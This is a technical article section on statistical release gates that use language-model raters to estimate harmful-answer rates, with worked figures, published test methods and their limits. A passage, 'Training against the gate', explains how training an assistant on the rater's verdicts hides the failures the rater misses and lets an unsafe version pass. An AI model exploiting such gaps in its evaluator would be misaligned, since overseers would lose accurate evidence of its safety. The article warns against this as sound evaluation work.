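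In an NIH webinar, the statistician Jay Kadane proposed a Bayesian method that uses several tests on each patient and does not assume their errors are independent. Without that assumption, two tests on one population leave more unknowns than the data can determine, so the answer depends heavily on the priors. A human reviewer and a language model probably share fewer mistakes than two language models do, so they suit this kind of method better, though their errors may still coincide on ambiguous outputs.

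## Deciding a release on a corrected estimate

A gate is a rule that a developer may release a system only after showing that some failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the company will release its assistant only if fewer than 5% of its answers are harmful. The corrected estimate of 2.7% is below that limit, but the true prevalence could still be above it if sampling error or a change in the rater's error rates made the estimate too low.

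### Where the burden of proof falls

A release gate is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that prevalence is at or above the limit. The company releases the assistant only if the data reject that hypothesis. The test caps the chance of releasing an assistant whose prevalence is too high, usually at 5%. The chance of holding back an assistant that is safe enough depends on how good the evaluation is.

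When the null hypothesis is that the assistant is unsafe, a poor evaluation leads to a refusal. For example, if the company had only a tenth of its calibration labels, an assistant would pass the test described below only with a raw rate under about 3.1%. An assistant that never gave a harmful answer would have a raw rate of about 4%, so it would usually fail. If the null hypothesis were instead that the assistant is safe, a poor evaluation would help the developer, because a handful of labels can hardly ever prove that a system exceeds a limit.

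### Converting the limit into a number of flags

Feng and colleagues built a test of this kind for automated raters. It leaves the raw rate as it is and moves the limit instead. If L is the limit on prevalence, an assistant exactly at the limit would have an expected raw rate of

p_L = (1 − Sp) + J·L.

For the company this is 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.05, or 8.05%. The raw rate has to be below that figure by more than chance would explain, so the test subtracts a margin to get a critical value:

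c = p_L − 1.645·√[p_L(1 − p_L)/n + L²·Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0].

The three terms are the sampling errors of the raw rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, all evaluated at the limit. For the company, the square root is 0.98 percentage points, so the margin is 1.61 points and the critical value is 6.44%. The company passes narrowly, with 620 flags in 10,000 against a maximum of 644.

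This result is consistent with the plain 95% interval around the corrected estimate, even though that interval runs from 0.3% to 5.1% and so includes the limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper end corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. At that level the critical value would be 6.13%, and the company would fail. The 90% interval, whose upper end is 4.7%, matches a one-sided 5% test. The company therefore has to choose the level before it sees the flags. For severe harms a 1% level may be more suitable, and the critical value would then be 5.8%.

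### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 5.1 in Feng and colleagues' paper shows that the chance of false certification is at most the chosen level plus remainder terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m1 and 1/√m0. This is weaker than the finite-sample control claimed in the abstract. For the company, the three rates are 0.01, 0.07 and 0.05. They add up to more than the 5% level, and the theorem does not give the constant that multiplies them. It therefore shows that the test works with enough data, but not that 600 calibration labels are enough.

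Working through the possible numbers of false flags gives a more reassuring answer for this case. An assistant at exactly 5% would pass about 3% of the time, because a calibration set that overstates the false positive rate also gives a larger margin. In other cases, the margin can be too small. Suppose a rater has no false positives and a sensitivity of 0.95, and its calibration set has 20 positives. There is a 36% chance that it catches all 20. If it does, the measured sensitivity is 100%, the sensitivity term in the margin is zero, and a system exactly at a 25% limit would pass about nine times in ten. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may lose precision with very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest exact binomial limits for such cases.

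The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. If the rater's true false positive rate were 2.5%, the company would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing 16 or more false flags among 400 negatives. If that happened, an assistant at exactly the limit would pass about 23% of the time, and so would every later version at the limit tested with the same calibration set.

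An example in the paper's appendix shows how overstating the rater's false positive rate can lead a test to certify a bad system. A classifier of tweets was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. The calibration set had only 25 tweets, and the rater happened to flag 9 of the 17 that the classifier had got right. This raised the converted limit to 67%, far above the raw rate of 45%, so the test certified the classifier. A test that used only the 25 human labels, which showed 8 errors, correctly did not certify it.

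### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues ran their test on simulated data and on three public datasets. Two small language models classified online comments from the Jigsaw dataset and tweets from Hate Speech Offensive, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. The third dataset, SafeRLHF, has human safety labels for answers from an older model, Alpaca-7B, and an unsafe answer counted as a failure. The raters were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per setting, each with new samples, for limits from 1% to 99%.

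The rate of false certification stayed at or below about 5%. The test certified more of the safe systems than human labels alone did when the rater was good, and fewer when the rater was poor. In one set of simulations with the rater's sensitivity fixed at 0.95, the test did clearly better than human labels alone when the rater's false positive rate was 5%, but no better when it was 50%.

Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified more safe systems than the rater-based test, especially with weak raters, but none matched an ideal test that used the rater's exact error rates. If the company knew these rates exactly, it could pass with up to 760 flags, rather than its current critical value of 644. Feng and colleagues show that an evaluator can close part of this gap by restricting the error rates to a plausible range, but the false certification rate may then exceed 5% if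 the true rates lie outside that range.

Their Theorem 5.4 says when the rater-based test is more likely to certify a safe system than a test on the same human labels alone. In large samples, with θ as the true prevalence, the condition is

J² > [L²·Se(1 − Se)/θ + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

At a prevalence of 2.7% and a limit of 5%, the right side of the condition is about 1.8 for the company's rater, and J² is 0.66. The rater's false positive rate would have to fall from 4% to about 0.7% to meet the condition. The table shows how often each test would pass an assistant whose true prevalence is 2.7%.

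| Test using 600 human labels | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' test, existing calibration set | 60% |
| Feng and colleagues' test, random target outputs | 64% |
| Human labels only, random target outputs | 90% |
| PPI++, random target outputs | 98% |

Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power because their test reports the rater's error rates, which help in choosing a better rater. But an evaluator can compute those error rates from the same labels and still use PPI++ to decide the release. Like the correction itself, the rater-based test is mainly useful when the labels come from somewhere other than the target.

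The experiments could not test whether calibration transfers to a different dataset, because the calibration and target outputs in every trial came from the same one. The theorems also assume a shared source. Feng and colleagues state that their method certifies a model relative to its calibration data, and they caution against relying on such certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

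### Changes in error rates that would reverse the decision

The company can ask how different the rater's error rates would have to be for its 620 flags to mean a prevalence of exactly 5%. Setting θ to L in the raw-rate identity and solving for the false positive rate gives

1 − Sp = (p − L·Se) / (1 − L).

Each pair of values that satisfies this equation is a tipping point:

| Sensitivity on the traffic | Specificity at which prevalence is 5% |
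|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.985 |
| 0.85 | 0.979 |
| 0.70 | 0.972 |
| 0.60 | 0.966 |
| 0.48 | 0.960 |

If sensitivity is still 0.85, prevalence reaches the limit when specificity is about 0.98 instead of 0.96. If specificity is still 0.96, sensitivity would have to fall to 0.48 for prevalence to reach the limit. The company can rule out a sensitivity that low more easily than a two-point rise in specificity. It can also combine smaller changes in both.

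Raters' error rates have changed by this much. Halving the false positive rate, as with GPT-5-mini, would be just enough to cross the limit. Changes like the HarmBench classifier's on stories would put the true prevalence at about 6%.

These calculations did not involve sampling error, so the test's margin offers little protection. If specificity on the traffic were 0.98, an assistant with a prevalence of exactly 5% would produce about 615 flags on average. With the company's calibration set, it would pass nearly 90% of the time, even though the gate's nominal error rate is 5%. Collecting more flags would raise the actual error rate further.

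Evaluators can report tipping points without collecting new data. Tipping points are most informative when reported alongside the largest changes measured for the same rater on similar material. A pass means little if the tipping point falls within the range of those measured changes.

### Very low limits

A developer may set a limit of 0.1% or less for severe failures, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, and the correction is close to useless at rates that low. Suppose the rater's false positive rate is 1%, lower than that of most raters described so far. If an assistant fails in 0.1% of its answers, then in 10,000 answers the rater would raise about 100 false flags and catch at most 10 real failures. To distinguish this assistant from one that never fails, the developer would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

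A standard error of 0.03 points, for example, gives a one-sided margin of about 0.05 points, which is half the limit. That precision requires about 110,000 labelled negatives (0.01 × 0.99/0.0003²).

A random sample of human labels does better. If prevalence were 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures among m random outputs would be 0.999^m, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 labels. So 3,000 random labels without a single failure are enough to pass the gate, and the rater plays no part. The disadvantage is that one failure among the 3,000 blocks the release, even if the system is well below the limit. Allowing for a few failures takes more labels but makes the gate less likely to refuse a safe system:

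| Failures allowed | Random labels needed | Chance of passing if prevalence is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 93% |

The company has to choose the row in advance. If it starts with the first row and moves down a row each time reviewers find a failure, it gives an unsafe system several chances to pass.

A rater can still help if reviewers check everything it flags. Suppose it flags about 1,000 of 100,000 answers, and reviewers confirm 20 failures. Specificity no longer matters, because reviewers have removed the false flags. An exact one-sided 95% limit puts the share of answers that are both harmful and flagged at no more than 0.029%. Prevalence could then reach 0.1% only if the rater caught fewer than 29% of failures. Reviewing about 1,000 answers therefore replaces a demanding requirement on specificity with a mild one on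 sensitivity. The company still needs evidence of that sensitivity from failures that people found without the rater's help.

### Testing more than once

A 5% chance of false certification applies to one test. If a developer tests ten unsafe versions, each exactly at the limit and each with its own data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance of a false pass grows in the same way when a developer retests one such version with new samples until it passes.

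The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the planned attempts. With two attempts, each test uses the 2.5% level and the company's critical value falls to 6.13%, so its 620 flags would no longer be low enough to pass. With ten attempts, the critical value is 5.5%.

This does not cover a developer who labels some outputs, looks at the result and decides whether to label more. Anytime-valid tests, such as those based on the e-values described earlier, allow for stopping decisions of that kind. Many of them use an e-process, a running score whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with few labels, rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 1 divided by the chosen significance level, which is 20 for a 5% test.

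A simple version for the company's gate needs only human labels on a random sample. The score starts at 1. Each harmless label multiplies it by 0.973/0.95, or 1.024, and each harmful one by 0.027/0.05, or 0.54. Each factor is the label's probability at the hoped-for prevalence of 2.7% divided by its probability at the limit of 5%. If reviewers found no harm, the score would reach 20 after 126 labels. If the true prevalence is 2.7%, reaching 20 takes about 450 labels on average. If the true prevalence is 5% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how many labels reviewers collect.

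Recent papers adapt these tests to different decisions:

- *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a rater and as few human labels as possible to decide whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it unchanged within a tolerance. It also cites a finding that limits how much a rater can help: correcting its predictions with a random labelled sample saves at most half of the labels when the rater is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.
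- *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose what to test next from what they have already found. It tests whether any failure modes exist, so a rejection there does not give a rate to compare with a limit.
- *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with raters that change over time. If a gate's raw rate moves between releases, either the assistant or the rater may have changed, and the method uses human labels to tell which.

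These methods control the error that comes from checking the results repeatedly, but they assume that the labels come from the population being measured. None of them makes an old calibration set valid for a new version.

### Choosing the rater on the same labels

Developers usually try several raters or prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. If they then use the same labels to measure its error rates, the measured rates will tend to be too low. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the rater on a separate validation set, or applying a correction such as Bonferroni if that is impossible.

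The direction of the resulting error depends on how the developer chooses. Suppose the company tries ten prompts that all have a false positive rate of 4% and make independent mistakes. The prompt with the fewest false flags would show about 10 among 400 negatives instead of the expected 16, a measured false positive rate of 2.5%. The company would then subtract too little from the raw rate and estimate a prevalence of about 4.5% instead of 2.7%. When failures are rare, choosing the rater that looks most accurate therefore tends to make the gate too strict. Overestimating sensitivity has the opposite effect, which matters more when failures are common.

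Choosing a rater because the assistant passes with it is much more dangerous. This favours raters whose false positive rates the calibration set happens to overstate, and with ten independent raters it could bring the chance of false certification close to 40%. A developer might do this unintentionally, for example by deciding after a failed gate that the rater's prompt was too sensitive and rewriting it.

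### Training against the gate

A developer whose assistant fails the gate will try to improve it, and the quickest way is to train the assistant on the rater's verdicts. As in the earlier example of training against the rater, this can make the corrected estimate far too low, which here lets the assistant pass when it should fail. Suppose an early version gives harmful answers 20% of the time. The rater catches 85% of them, so in every 100 answers it catches 17 harmful ones and misses 3. Training removes the failures the rater catches until the raw rate falls to 6.2%, but the failures it misses remain.

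At that point about 2.4% of answers are harmful and caught, and 3% are harmful and missed. True prevalence is 5.4%, above the limit, but the corrected estimate is still 2.7%, so the assistant passes. The rater's sensitivity on the new version is 0.45. A fall from 0.85 to below the tipping point of 0.48 would be surprising after a change of topic or style, but training against the rater can easily cause one.

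Keeping the release gate's rater out of training means that training doesn't directly reward failures the rater misses. Using a different model as the training rater helps only if the two models miss different failures, and frontier models share many of their mistakes. It is safer to measure the gate rater's misses on the final version by having people label some of that version's unflagged answers.

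The same problem arises without training if engineers read the flagged answers, fix those cases and run the gate again. Each round removes failures that the rater detects. A gate therefore works best as a final check on a version that the developer has finished improving by other means.

### Guarantees for single verdicts

Some methods limit the rater's mistakes on individual outputs instead of estimating a rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses labelled data to set an uncertainty threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the share of wrong verdicts among those the rater gives is below a target. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, the rater searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if its uncertainty is still too high.

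They tested four small raters on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four collections. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations, but meeting the target reduced coverage, the share of answers on which the rater gave a verdict. With a target of 5%, coverage was never above 21% and was often zero. With a target of 20%, it ranged from 14% to 100%. The true labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so any mistakes by that model affect the measured error rates.

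Such a guarantee suits a filter that must judge each output. It is not a sufficient basis for a release decision, because it limits the total number of wrong verdicts without separately limiting false flags and misses. Even a rater that never flagged anything would meet a 5% target on the company's answers. The guarantee does imply that prevalence among the accepted verdicts differs from the raw rate by no more than the target. For the company, that range would be 1.2% to 11.2%, excluding any answers on which the rater abstained.

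Badshah and colleagues also show that correcting for choosing thresholds on the same data can greatly reduce coverage. Their procedure searches many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair with the highest coverage, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee. A Bonferroni correction for the whole search lowered coverage at a 20% target from 82% to 5% on one collection and from 100% to 93% on another. They call the correction very loose, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers, and they use the uncorrected thresholds in their main results.

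Per-item guarantees also depend on transfer. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the model under evaluation or the rater requires recalibration. They tested one kind of drift by repeating the web searches about three months later. Many of the retrieved pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below the targets.

Related methods cover other kinds of decisions. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the verifiers that check individual runs of an AI agent. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for language-model judgments covered only choices between two alternatives, and aims to extend them to longer lists.

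### What evaluators publish

Feng and colleagues write that current practice mostly treats a rater's outputs as the truth, without modelling its errors. Fiedler writes that it is common to report a rater's raw outputs without correction or confidence intervals. These are general remarks about evaluation with language models, not evidence of how a particular developer decides its releases. Fiedler also cites guidance from LangChain and Microsoft that recommends rerunning a new rater on the same human-labelled data, but this does not address changes in the outputs being rated.

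Readers can conclude little from a release document that gives only a raw rate. If a rater flagged 0.5% of outputs and caught at least half of the failures, prevalence is at most about 1%, apart from sampling error. The same rate is compatible with no failures, and if the rater caught only a tenth of them, prevalence could be 5%. Publishing the four counts of the calibration table and the number of rated outputs would let readers repeat the test and find its tipping points. They would also need to know where the calibration outputs came from, whether the developer used the rater in training, and how many times it ran the gate.

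### Pass, fail or collect more labels

With a single critical value, a release can be refused either because the data show that prevalence is above the limit or because they are too weak to show which side of the limit it is on. A second critical value, as far above the converted limit as the first is below it, separates these two cases. The first row of the table gives the resulting ranges for the company. The second row gives the ranges without assuming exact transfer, allowing any sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 and any specificity from 0.95 to 0.98.

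| Assumption about the rater's error rates | Pass | Collect more labels | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the calibration set | Up to 644 flags | 645 to 965 | 966 or more |
| Anywhere in the stated ranges | Up to 502 flags | 503 to 972 | 973 or more |

The company's count of 620 flags is a pass in the first row and inconclusive in the second. Which row applies depends on the evidence that the rater's error rates transfer from the calibration set. The company built that set in advance and a third of it is harmful, so it provides very little evidence of transfer.

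The conditions for the three outcomes are:

- **Pass** if the one-sided upper limit on prevalence is below the gate's limit, and stays below it for every plausible pair of error rates or comes from human labels on the version to be released. The company must have fixed the limit, the level, the rater and the number of attempts beforehand. Outputs that the rater refused to judge count as part of the target.
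- **Fail** if the lower limit on prevalence is above the gate's limit for every plausible pair of error rates. More labels are then unlikely to help, and the assistant itself has to change.
- **Collect more labels** in every other case, and do not release in the meantime. The new labels should come from the current version, and the company should either reserve part of its permitted error for the second look or use an anytime-valid test.

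The company's best next step is to label 300 flagged and 300 unflagged answers from current traffic. If reviewers find 112 harmful answers in the first group and 1 in the second, the exact upper limit on prevalence among the 10,000 answers is about 4.4%. Halving the permitted error to account for the earlier look raises that limit to 4.7%, and the assistant still passes. If they instead find 255 and 3, the estimate is 6.2% with a lower limit of about 5.2%, and the assistant fails, even though the rater flagged 620 answers in both cases.
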